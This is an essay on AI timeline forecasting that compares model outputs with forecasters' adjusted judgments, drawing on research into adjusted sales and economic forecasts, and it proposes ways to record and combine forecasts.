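Gregory Lewis found it ironic that the independent impression, which people usually shouldn't act on, is more useful for others to hear than the blended view, because it lets them do their own averaging. One reader of his essay thought it best to state both, but preferred the independent impression if someone states only one. She worried that calls for modesty would lead people to publish only the blended view.

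Another reply to Lewis suggested separating three things: what a person's own model implies, what they believe after allowing for the model's possible flaws and other evidence, and what they believe after also giving weight to their peers' views. Timeline forecasters rarely publish the second on its own. The AI Futures Project gives a model output and a final forecast, and both can include deference to other people's views.

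Some forecasters report timelines that lean toward their own view. A commenter on *broad timelines* gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The commenter said these figures were somewhat closer to their own view than to their all-things-considered one, to avoid "deference cascades". Full deference would have made the median later and the distribution a bit wider, and would also have raised the chance of very short timelines. The commenter found it hard to separate the two views completely because their own had come from talking to many different people.

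Shading reduces double counting, but it produces a number somewhere between an impression and a belief, and readers can't tell how much deference remains in it. Publishing both the impression and the belief solves this, but it complicates the message. It also takes more work, because the forecaster has to judge what they would think if they had heard other people's arguments but not their conclusions.

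Forecasters who work together face some pressure to agree. After the August 2026 update, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI had not drawn closer over the years. Lifland found this somewhat concerning, and a member of the group wanted more internal discussion. Another reader preferred forecasting groups to keep a variety of views, without pressure to conform. Discussion would help if Kokotajlo or Lifland convinced the other that, for example, uplift doubles every four months. If they moved their medians closer without being convinced, their forecasts would look more reliable without any new evidence. Readers could detect and remove this deference only if the forecasters labelled it, as the group did with Kokotajlo's doubling time.

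## What other fields have found about adjusting model forecasts

Nobody can yet check an AI timeline against the arrival of AC or TED-AI, but companies and economists have adjusted model forecasts for decades, and researchers have compared thousands of these adjusted forecasts with what happened. Adjusting improved accuracy in some settings and reduced it in others, and the failures followed patterns that timeline forecasters can look for in their own adjustments.

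### Sales forecasts in four companies

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) covers 66,068 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. Software at each company forecast a product's sales one week or one month ahead by extrapolating from its past sales. Staff from departments such as sales and marketing then met to review the forecasts and changed the ones they thought were wrong, often because of a planned promotion. They changed 19% of the forecasts overall, but the share ranged from 8% for one of the retailer's product groups to 92% at a food company.

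This table gives the errors before and after adjustment, as percentages of actual sales. The averages leave out the most extreme cases.

| Adjustments | Number | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
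| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

Downward adjustments improved forecasts at every company. Upward adjustments increased the average error, and at the retailer they doubled it. At the manufacturers, upward adjustments reduced the median error, so a few very bad ones caused most of the increase in the average. Such cases weigh heavily in an average of percentage errors, because a forecast can exceed actual sales by several hundred per cent but can't fall short by more than 100%.

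Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, blame optimism for the difference. Staff who estimate a promotion's effect alongside enthusiastic marketing colleagues tend to expect too much, but they are more realistic about bad news. For about a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments, sales turned out even lower than the software had forecast.

The manufacturers' adjustments reduced the average error of the forecasts they changed by 3.6 percentage points. If they had made only the downward adjustments, the average error over the same forecasts would have fallen by about 9 points.

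The retailer's results were so bad that Fildes and Goodwin looked for another explanation. They found that its staff were often estimating how much stock to hold, a level that demand would rarely exceed, while the software was forecasting likely demand. Scoring both numbers against actual sales made the staff look worse than they were. Similarly, comparing one timeline's mode with another's median can create a gap where there is no disagreement.

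Larger adjustments were more often in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 74% of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that people need a good reason to risk a large change, while they make many small ones to show they are doing their job. But when Fildes and colleagues simulated a ban on the smallest half of all adjustments, accuracy generally didn't improve. Since small adjustments did little harm, the best reason to avoid them is that they take time.

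### Economic forecasts

Economists' adjustments have a better record. In 1990 Stephen McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, obtained two sets of forecasts from each of four prominent forecasters. The forecaster's model generated one set mechanically, and the forecaster had published the other after adjusting the model's output. Of 841 forecasts for the following quarter, 62% were more accurate after adjustment.

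Much of the benefit probably came from newer data. Adjusting improved 90% of the forecasts of short-term interest rates but only 36% of the forecasts of imports. The forecasters could look up current interest rates at any time, while their models used quarterly figures, but they had little reliable current data on imports.

The advantage of adjusted forecasts shrank at longer horizons. One quarter ahead, they had a lower average error for 18 of 21 economic variables. That number fell to 14 at four quarters ahead and 11 at eight quarters ahead. Two of the four forecasters accounted for the whole decline, while the other two improved their long forecasts about as often as their short ones. These long-range results come from only three years of data, so they are much less certain than the one-quarter results.

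McNees also compared the size of each adjustment with the model error it was meant to correct. An adjustment improves a forecast if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of that error. In forecasts one quarter ahead, 46% of adjustments went in the right direction but were too small. Another 17% were too large but still improved the forecast, and 11% were so large that they made it worse. The remaining 26% went in the wrong direction.

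### Adjusting too much

The same rule holds on average over many forecasts. Let e be the model's error, meaning the outcome minus the model's forecast, and let a be the adjustment. Adjusting changes the squared error from e² to

(e − a)² = e² − 2ea + a².

So adjusting reduces the average squared error if the average of ea is more than half the average of a². The ratio

w = average of ea ÷ average of a²

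is the fraction of each adjustment that the forecaster should have made, judging with hindsight. If w is 1, the adjustments were the right size on average. If w is ½, the forecaster went twice as far as they should have and did no better than the model alone. Legerstee, Franses and Paap (2011), in *Do experts incorporate statistical model forecasts and should they?*, derive a similar condition, in which an expert's intuition helps only if its covariance with the outcome is more than half its own variance.

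Fildes and colleagues estimated a version of w for the companies they studied. For the manufacturers, it was 0.99 for downward adjustments and 0.45 for upward ones. For the retailer, it was 0.62 for downward and 0.27 for upward. Average error fell in the two groups with values above ½ and rose in the other two. The manufacturers' downward adjustments were about the right size, but their upward ones should have been less than half as large.

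In McNees's data, w was above ½ for 54 of 71 combinations of forecaster and economic variable, so the economists' adjustments usually helped. By a lenient statistical test, w was less than 1 for 32 combinations and greater than 1 for only 13, so smaller adjustments would have helped more.

Philip Hans Franses and Rianne Legerstee studied a pharmaceutical company based in the Netherlands. Its headquarters sent automatic sales forecasts to local experts around the world, who then produced their own. In *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (2010), where SKU means an individual stocked product, they found that forecasts by experts in 35 countries were at best as accurate as the model's and more often less accurate. The experts had put too much weight on their own contribution. In *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2011),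 they found that the experts also reduced accuracy at all the longer horizons studied, though least at the most distant ones, and that giving the adjustments less weight improved the results.

Habit seems to be part of the problem. In *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts*, Franses and Legerstee (2009) found that an expert's earlier adjustment influenced the next one about three times as much as the model's past errors did. In *Do statistical forecasting models for SKU-level data benefit from including past expert knowledge?* (2013), they tested whether the experts knew about something the models regularly left out, and found that on average the experts did not seem to.

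*What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts relative to model forecasts?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) describes a survey in which 22 of 42 experts said they did not use the model's forecast as an input, so they weren't adjusting it at all. Their forecasts tended to differ more from the model's, and larger differences went with larger errors. This seems to conflict with the finding that large adjustments helped at the four companies. A likely reason is that large adjustments at those companies usually reflected specific news, while a large difference at the pharmaceutical company often meant that the expert had ignored the model.

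### Averaging a model with a separate judgment

A forecaster who ignores the model can still be useful if someone else combines the two forecasts. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) studied five business forecasting situations, including buyers' predictions of fashion sales from catalogues. In all five, combining the model's and manager's forecasts beat using either one alone. R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, was on average 0.09, or 16%, higher for the combination than for the better of the two, equivalent to a rise from about 0.56 to 0.65.

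Blattberg and Hoch recommended isolating a manager's intuition by fitting a line that predicts the manager's forecasts from the model's. The intuition is the difference between the manager's forecast and the line's prediction. For example, suppose the line is 100 units plus 0.9 times the model's forecast. When the model forecasts 1,000 units, the line predicts that the manager will also forecast 1,000. If the manager forecasts 1,150, the extra 150 is intuition. If these differences tend to be positive when sales exceed the model's forecast and negative when sales fall short of it, the manager knows something that the model doesn't include.

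Blattberg and Hoch suggested giving the model and the manager equal weight. This works well when the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the outcome, which researchers call bracketing. Suppose a model's forecast for a milestone was 2029, a separate judgment was 2036, and the milestone arrives in 2032. The forecasts are off by three and four years, but their average is off by only half a year. If both forecasts are too early, say 2029 and 2031, their average is 2030, which is off by two years, the mean of the individual errors of three years and one year. The average can therefore be less accurate than the better forecast, but its error is never larger than the mean of the two errors.

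In *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009), Franses and Legerstee found bracketing in only about 27% of the pharmaceutical company's short-range forecasts. They also calculated the best weight for the model in 444 combinations of country and horizon. The weights varied widely but averaged about 0.5, and some mixture beat both the model alone and the expert alone in 89% of cases. The 89% figure overstates the benefit of mixing, because they chose each weight after seeing the outcomes, and only two of the 21 possible weights used the model or the expert alone. The average near 0.5 is better evidence for mixing, and the best weights were closer to 0.5 where bracketing was more common.

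Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, reviewed 30 comparisons in which researchers had set equal weights in advance. Averaging reduced the typical error by 12.5%, with a range of 3 to 24%. One of the studies, by Weinberg, covered attendance at 15 performing-arts events. The managers' average error was 34.8% and the model's was 31.2%, but a simple average of their forecasts was off by 28.9%.

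Forecasts that are combined should also come from different kinds of methods. In Lobo and Nair's study of company earnings, combining two sets of analysts' judgments reduced the error by 0.6%, combining two statistical extrapolations reduced it by 2.1%, and combining one set of judgments with one extrapolation reduced it by 5.2%.

Better weights than 50:50 usually exist, but a forecaster has to choose them before knowing the outcome. When MacLaughlin ranked 12 American economic forecasting services by accuracy, those that did well in 1971 tended to do badly in 1972, so weights based on the 1971 ranking would have favoured the wrong services the next year. Unequal weights did better in fields with long, stable records, such as predicting how much rain runs off into rivers. Armstrong advises starting with equal weights and departing from them only with strong evidence.

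### Broken legs

Equal weighting is a mistake when the person knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula completely, because its data came from evenings when the man's leg was not broken.

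But people see broken legs too often. In experiments that Fildes and colleagues review, people changed statistical forecasts even when they had no extra information, because they saw patterns in random variation. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, participants kept doing this while a screen showed them that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. People also come up with explanations easily. Fildes and Goodwin describe a financial news channel that used the news of Saddam Hussein's capture to explain a rise in the price of US government bonds, then used it again half an hour later to explain a fall.

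A real broken-leg case requires a reliable fact with a known effect that the formula doesn't already include. Many adjustments rely on information the formula does include. Some of the pharmaceutical company's experts said in a survey that they based their changes partly on recent sales, which they knew the model had already used. Legerstee and colleagues warn that this can count the same information twice.

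One remedy is to give the judge different information from what the model uses. *Effective Judgmental Forecasting in the Context of Fashion Products* (Seifert, Siemsen and colleagues, 2015) reports a field experiment in which people in the music industry predicted the chart positions of new singles. Their predictions were most useful for combining with a statistical forecast when they had information about the context of each release but no historical data. Without the history, they concentrated on the irregular features that a linear model misses.

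### What carries over to AI timelines

Sales staff make hundreds of forecasts and see the outcomes within weeks, whereas a timeline forecaster will see AC arrive only once. In April 2025, the more complex of Lifland's two models had a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, and his final date was about mid-2030. His adjustment will have helped if the milestone arrives after the midpoint between those dates, around September 2029, and hurt if it arrives earlier. Either result will be a single observation, far too little data to estimate w. Nobody can therefore conclude from the manufacturers' 0.45 that Lifland should have moved his date by less than half as much.

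The lack of feedback also makes it hard for forecasters to know how much to trust themselves. In a laboratory study by Fischer and Harvey, which Armstrong reviews, people combined forecasts from four sources. Their combined forecasts were more accurate than an equally weighted average when they had good feedback about each source's accuracy, and less accurate when the feedback was poor. Timeline forecasters get quick feedback on benchmarks and revenue, but not on whether these predict the automation of coding. Someone who gives their model 80% of the weight and their intuition 20% is therefore choosing weights with poor feedback, as Fischer and Harvey's subjects were when they did worse than a simple average.

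The case for equal weights applies here only if the two forecasts are separate. Blattberg and Hoch combined models with managers' own forecasts, whereas an all-things-considered timeline already includes the model. If the forecaster gave the model and their own judgment equal weight, averaging the result with the model again reduces the judgment's weight to a quarter. The judgment is also rarely separate from the model, because the forecaster chose the model's parameters.

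The strongest argument against adjusting doesn't apply to timeline models. The pharmaceutical company's software re-estimated its models every month from actual sales, and its forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low, so an expert who almost always raised them was making a mistake. A timeline model can't be corrected this way, because many of its parameters are guesses and there are no past arrivals of AC to fit it to. Lifland has repeatedly put full coding automation later than his models did, but that alone doesn't show he was wrong.

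This is still a reason to check whether a forecaster is adjusting out of habit. A forecaster who repeats an adjustment after improving the model should be able to say which omission still justifies it. Lifland partly did this when he asked for a smaller allowance for mistakes in the new model.

A weak model isn't enough to justify an adjustment either. The retailer's software was less accurate than assuming that next week's sales would equal the latest figure. Its staff's upward changes made the forecasts even worse, partly because they confused forecasts with stock levels. A forecaster who distrusts a model has reason to look for better information before adjusting its forecast.

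Broken legs, the relevant facts a model omits, are harder to judge when the event being forecast is unprecedented. A company planning a promotion can look up how earlier promotions affected sales. But there has never been an automated coder, so even a forecaster who correctly identifies an omitted factor may have little idea how large its effect will be. One example is the automation of chip production, which Lifland expected to speed up takeoff.

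METR's November 2026 estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was closer to a real broken-leg case, because it was a specific measurement that conflicted with the August models. An allowance for undiscovered mistakes is further from one because it isn't based on any particular fact.

The studies of sales and economic forecasts also scored forecasts of single numbers, such as next month's sales, so they don't test whether a forecaster should widen a distribution, which is a large part of what Lifland and Halstead did. Moving a 90% date much later could be wise even if moving the median was a mistake.

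Almost none of this evidence covers forecasts several years ahead. McNees's longest forecasts looked two years ahead, and the pharmaceutical company's looked one year ahead. McNees's economists seem to have benefited most from having better information about the present than their models had, an advantage that shrinks for longer forecasts. Private knowledge of an unreleased AI model should similarly help more in estimating the chance that AC arrives in the next year than the chance that it arrives after 2040.

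Sales staff wanted higher sales, so their optimistic adjustments needed the most scrutiny. The same warning about motives applies to timeline forecasters, but they don't all want the same outcome. Someone raising money for an AI company may prefer early dates, someone who fears the technology may hope for late ones, and someone who has published a scenario set in 2027 has a reputation tied to that year. Each should ask for better evidence before moving a forecast towards the date they would like.

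Fildes and Goodwin recommend writing down the reason for every adjustment to a model's forecast and reviewing the reasons after large errors. In their survey, 69% of companies said they recorded reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively. Timeline forecasters usually publish their reasons, but they seldom say how many months each reason was worth. If Kokotajlo had given those numbers in December 2025, he could have revisited each adjustment when new evidence arrived, years before anyone can score the final date.

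## Which forecast has done better on AI so far

Some AI forecasts are old enough for their inputs to have proved right or wrong. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report.

### Biological anchors

Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She based several estimates on biology, such as the amount of computation a human brain does, and took a weighted average. She then projected the growth of the largest training run anyone would pay for, measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. In her model, transformative AI arrives when that run is large enough to train it.

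The model's median for transformative AI was around 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. Cotra's own view was similar, because her other ways of thinking about the question didn't change it much. By 2022 her personal median was about 2040, and she gave a 35% chance by 2036. Her odds had roughly tripled, from 15:85 to 35:65, which implies that she considered what she had learned in those two years about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

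Her main reason for the ten-year change was that she had redefined the AI she was forecasting so that it had to do less. In 2020 she had pictured an AI that could do almost all remote work, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the AIs doing it would soon build AIs that could do the rest. If people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, but AI researchers made the field ten times as fast, the work would take one year. She also thought that these AIs would not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so companies could train them on short tasks, which takes less computation.

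She also corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by nearly a factor of ten. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that correction alone brings the milestone about 21 months closer.

The largest error was elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares the growth that Cotra's model assumed with later measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. (The 2.8 in this table follows from the other two assumptions.)

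| Yearly growth | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Computing power of the largest training run | 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

Effective compute doubled about 3.4 times a year instead of the assumed 1.8, and algorithms account for 1.2 of the missing 1.6 doublings.

Cotra had used her judgment to adjust her model's rate of algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The amount had halved about every 16 months, so algorithms became 1.7 times as efficient each year. She suspected that narrow, easily measured tasks exaggerate progress, so she assumed a slower rate of about 1.3. Later research suggested that the AlexNet study had instead understated progress, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already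 found most of the improvements. Algorithms for the most advanced AIs were improving faster.

Without Cotra's adjustment, the model's effective compute would have grown about 4.7-fold a year. At constant growth, an increase that takes 30 years at 3.6-fold a year takes about 25 at 4.7-fold, so the adjustment made the model's forecast roughly five years later. It is one of the few adjustments in AI forecasting that anyone can already score, and it made the forecast worse. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input, and that some readers would want to adjust the rate in the opposite direction.

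When she gave an earlier date in 2022, she did not cite the measured rate of algorithmic progress as a reason, although she did expect more investment and AI assistance to speed up research. Her personal forecast improved on her model mostly for reasons other than correcting the model's biggest error. She also had two more years of news to draw on, while the published model's date was still 2050.

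Both of her 2020 forecasts were too late and too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, blamed this on the model's use of single values instead of distributions for important inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

### Rerunning an old model with new data

Comparing a forecaster with an old model is fairer if the model is also updated with new data. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which added AI-assisted research to Cotra's approach in 2023, can be updated this way, and newer data moves its forecast from about 2040 to about 2030.

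Astral Codex Ten relies on a 2025 rerun by John Crox, who made two main changes. Using Epoch's growth rates moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Assuming that the AIs of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks moved it from 2040 to 2032. Together, the two changes moved it to late 2028. Crox then allowed for growth to slow as training runs became too expensive, and got an average of 2030.

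The rerun gives a date about ten years earlier than Cotra's 2022 median and much closer to what forecasters now expect. This suggests that the equations were sound and the inputs were out of date. But the 2.5% was a judgment. Crox admitted that it was hard to base on data and thought anything from 1 to 10% was plausible. Some of the improvement therefore came from what people had learned about AI between 2023 and 2025.

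### Lifland's 2030 against his model's 2028

In both December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland said that the final date he gave in April 2025 for the superhuman coder looked more accurate than his preferred model's date of December 2028. No superhuman coder had arrived, so he could only compare the two dates with what he expected at the time. The midpoint between them is about September 2029, so any forecast he made after April 2025 supports his adjustment to the model if it predicts a date later than that midpoint.

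| Date of forecast | Lifland's expectation | Closer April 2025 date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC in mid 2032 | 2030 |
| April 2026 | AC in mid 2030 | 2030 |
| August 2026 | AC in January 2030 | 2030 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | December 2028 |

An AI that makes all human researchers obsolete should also be able to do their coding, so the November forecast implies a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The verdict on which forecast has done better changed within three months, though no milestone was reached in that time. Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting to the new evidence, but he would be surprised if nobody had something close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown. On current evidence, Lifland's adjustment probably made his forecast worse.

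That doesn't mean he was wrong to make it. If the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, his closest April 2025 median will be August 2027, which came from the simpler model. But that date was so early partly because of mistakes the group has since fixed, including the interpolation bug, so the model would have come close by luck.

Kokotajlo's adjustment from December 2025 is easier to score because it rested partly on a near-term prediction. He added a year to his model's dates, in part because he thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, faster than the 5.5 months he had assumed. The trend could still slow in 2027, but so far this reason for his adjustment looks mistaken.

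FutureSearch had expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to delay AI development. In its April 2026 review, it still considered all three real but doubted that they would slow development so much, and it reported moving its median from 2032 to 2031. However, 2032 was its model's output from a year earlier, and its all-things-considered median had been 2033, so it is unclear whether its forecast moved by one year or two.

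The review also lists events that resembled the *AI 2027* scenario, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos gaining strong hacking abilities as a by-product of getting better at coding. These resemblances are some evidence that the scenario describes the right sort of future. They are much weaker evidence about its speed, because the same events could happen even if the superhuman coder doesn't arrive until 2032.

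### How fast reality follows the scenario

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantitative prediction a pace, where 100% means that progress is on schedule and 50% means that it is half as fast as predicted. The overall pace was about 65% in February 2026. By August, after more results had come in, the group put it at 70 to 90%.

The 65% figure is an average across categories of prediction. The 15 individual predictions have a higher mean, 75%, and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which had grown nearly on schedule. The group preferred the lower figure because it cares more about what AIs can do than about how many chips companies have.

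Even the lower figure supports Lifland's model over his adjustment. At a steady 65%, the scenario's full automation of coding would arrive in late 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group got mid-2028. Both dates are closer to the model's December 2028 than to the adjusted 2030. Lifland helped publish this calculation while his median for AC was still in the early 2030s, so one of his methods already supported the adjustment while another counted against it.

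The results also vary by measure. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5% in mid 2025, below the predicted 85%. Time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the group's original published graph, which contained an error. On this measure, the forecast looks accurate or much too fast depending on which version is used.

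By November the scenario looked too slow on one important measure. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration METR attributed to AI at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR plotted the test scores of all Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, and found that the line became about twice as steep around October 2025. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could conclude that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the trend.

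The cause of the acceleration is disputed. According to Rodriguez, METR ruled out extra computing power, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Naam also argues that *AI 2027* was far too optimistic about real work inside the companies, where AIs succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The scenario's curve was over 100 times higher. If that ratio stayed constant, the scenario would be ahead of reality by nearly seven doublings, or two years at METR's latest pace. The delay would be longer if the ratio is growing, as Naam's evidence suggests.

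### What near-term results can and can't score

Suppose that in a model, a milestone is 12 doublings of time horizon away and each doubling takes four months, so the wait is 48 months. Ana and Ben both adjust this to 60 months. Ana thinks each doubling takes five months, while Ben thinks the milestone is 15 doublings away.

| | Wait | Growth in time horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 48 months | 8x |
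| Ana | 60 months | 5.3x |
| Ben | 60 months | 8x |

If the horizon grows eightfold in the first year, Ana's adjustment looks wrong. That result wouldn't show whether Ben's is right, because he and the model agree about everything before the twelfth doubling. Near-term results can test a predicted growth rate but not a threshold that no AI has reached. No benchmark result has yet shown whether Lifland's threshold for the superhuman coder was better than Jurkovic's much lower one.

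A survey about 2025 had the same limitation. Epoch AI analysed 421 people's forecasts of what AI would achieve that year. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers. Their median forecasts were close on some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench (1.1 against an actual 1.13) and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems (40% against 40.7%). They were too low on Cybench, a set of hacking problems (62% against 82%), and on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion against $30.4 billion).

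People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 tended to forecast faster progress on the benchmarks, but they scored about as well as people with later timelines. The average scores were −0.014 and 0.059, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). A year of benchmark results did little to show whose timelines were better. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, and more benchmark results can't settle that.

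Cotra came third in the survey. A forecaster whose model is off by decades can still predict the next year very well, and the reverse is presumably possible too.

The survey also gives a little evidence about widening a distribution. The respondents' 80% intervals contained the actual result 70 to 87% of the time for the five benchmarks, but only 58% for revenue. Their intervals were about the right width for the benchmarks and too narrow for revenue. However, everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome, so this evidence comes from only a handful of outcomes.

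A three-month adjustment to a timeline would be hard to check against one model's score because of measurement error, though a trend across many models gives a better test. Even after METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the latest pace. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

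### Why one arrival won't settle it

The arrival of AC will be weak evidence about whether someone adjusted their model's forecast well. Halstead, for example, reduced his model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%. If AC arrives by then, the model will have given that outcome 70/60 = 1.17 times as much probability as he did, so someone who began by thinking the two forecasts equally good should end up only 54% confident in the model. If it doesn't, his adjusted forecast will have given that outcome 40/30 = 1.33 times as much probability as the model did, and the same person should end up only 57% confident in the adjustment.

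The exact date will add some information, but that information will still come from one event. Suppose a skilled forecaster's adjustments bring them closer to the truth 60% of the time, about as often as those of McNees's economists, while an unskilled forecaster's do so half the time. One success is only 1.2 times as likely for the skilled forecaster. Even 60 successes in 100 unrelated forecasts are only about seven times as likely. Forecasts about AI in the same year are related, since one breakthrough can raise revenue, benchmark scores and coding uplift together, so it would take more than 100 of them to provide that much evidence.

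### A record that someone could score

Forecasters can still learn a lot more than they do now if they write the right things down in advance:

- the model's full distribution, with the date, the parameters and a saved copy of the code
- the final distribution from the same day, for the same milestone and under the same conditions
- each adjustment in months, with the reason for it and a result that would count against it
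- predictions from both the model and the forecaster for things that will be known within a year.

An invented entry might look like this.

| | Model | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Median for AC | March 2030 | January 2031 |
| Chance of AC by the end of 2028 | 30% | 22% |
| Growth in time horizon over the next year | 8x | 6x |
| Growth in the leading company's revenue over the next year | 4x | 4x |

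The forecaster attributes six of the ten extra months to a shortage of training data, which should already be slowing the growth of time horizon, and four to unknown mistakes. If the horizon grows eightfold, the forecaster has a reason to drop the six months but not the four. If it grows sixfold, the shortage becomes more believable, though something else might have caused the slower growth. Comparing actual revenue with the prediction can test the model but not the adjustment, because both columns give the same figure.

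Because the code is saved, anyone can also put new data into the old model a year later and see whether the result beats the forecaster's original judgment. Crox's rerun of Davidson's model, for example, seems to have beaten Cotra's 2022 median. If updated models usually do better, the forecaster would gain more from updating the inputs often than from adjusting the output.

The AI Futures Project already keeps much of this record. It publishes dated forecasts with each forecaster's parameters, and its February 2026 grading lists figures from the *AI 2027* scenario to check at the end of 2026, including $55 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company. Because these predictions come from the scenario, checking them can show whether *AI 2027* was too fast, but not whether Lifland's model or his adjustments to it deserve more trust. To test that, he would have to publish two predictions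 of the same revenue figure, one from the model alone and one that includes his adjustments.

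## Methods for combining a model with a judgment

A forecaster can combine a model's distribution with a separate judgment in several ways. These methods often give similar medians but quite different late tails, and some also change what the forecast implies about later milestones.

This section compares the methods using two invented forecasts of the number of years until the milestone arrives. Both are lognormal distributions with a log standard deviation of 0.8. The model's forecast has a median of 4 years and an 80% interval from 1.4 to 11.2 years. The judgment, which is what the forecaster would believe without the model, has a median of 9 years and an 80% interval from 3.2 to 25.1 years.

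### Shifting and stretching

The simplest adjustment adds the same delay, d, to every rollout:

new wait = old wait + d.

Adding two years to each of the model's rollouts gives a median of 6 years and an 80% interval from 3.4 to 13.2. A stretch that multiplies every wait by 1.5 also gives a median of 6, but the interval runs from 2.2 to 16.7.

A shift suits a delay of known length that affects every possible future, such as a wait for a new data centre, but it makes early arrival too unlikely. After the two-year shift, the milestone has no chance of arriving within two years, although that chance was 19% under the model and 3% even under the judgment. The stretch leaves an 8% chance. Stretching suits a forecaster who thinks progress will be slower than the model assumes all the way to the milestone. It is wrong for a one-off delay, because it adds six months to a one-year wait and ten years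 to a 20-year wait.

A forecaster who also thinks the model is too confident can widen the distribution around its new median:

new wait = M′ × (old wait ÷ M)^c.

M is the old median, M′ is the new one, and any c above 1 widens the spread. With M = 4, M′ = 6 and c = 1.25, the 80% interval runs from 1.7 to 21.6 years.

In December 2025, Lifland adjusted his model's output by moving his median for AC a year and a half later and his 90% date from 2062 to 2085. Shifting the whole distribution by a year and a half would have moved the 90% date to about 2064, and stretching it to match the new median would have moved it to about 2074. He therefore widened the distribution more than either method would have.

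Adjusting the forecast for each milestone separately can produce inconsistent forecasts. After the August 2026 update, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo's final median was December 2028 for the superhuman AI researcher but November 2028 for TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. TED-AI should be able to do AI research too, so its median shouldn't be earlier than the superhuman AI researcher's.

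### The linear pool

The linear pool averages the two forecasts' probabilities at each date:

F(t) = w × F_M(t) + (1 − w) × F_J(t).

A linear pool is a weighted average of the model's and the judgment's probabilities that the milestone arrives within a given number of years. At six years, the model gives 69% and the judgment 31%, so a pool with equal weights gives 50%, which makes its median six years. It reaches 90% at about 19 years. A forecaster who allows for the chance that the model is wrong is also using a linear pool, with their fallback view as the second forecast.

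The pool is wider than either forecast because it includes their disagreement. On the log scale, its variance is

0.8² + ½ × ½ × (ln 9 − ln 4)² = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80,

which gives a log standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 0.8. The 0.64 is the average variance of the two forecasts, and the 0.16 comes from the distance between them. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, gives the general formula and points out an awkward consequence. Seeking out forecasts that differ helps when someone is averaging single numbers, but it can make a pooled distribution too wide.

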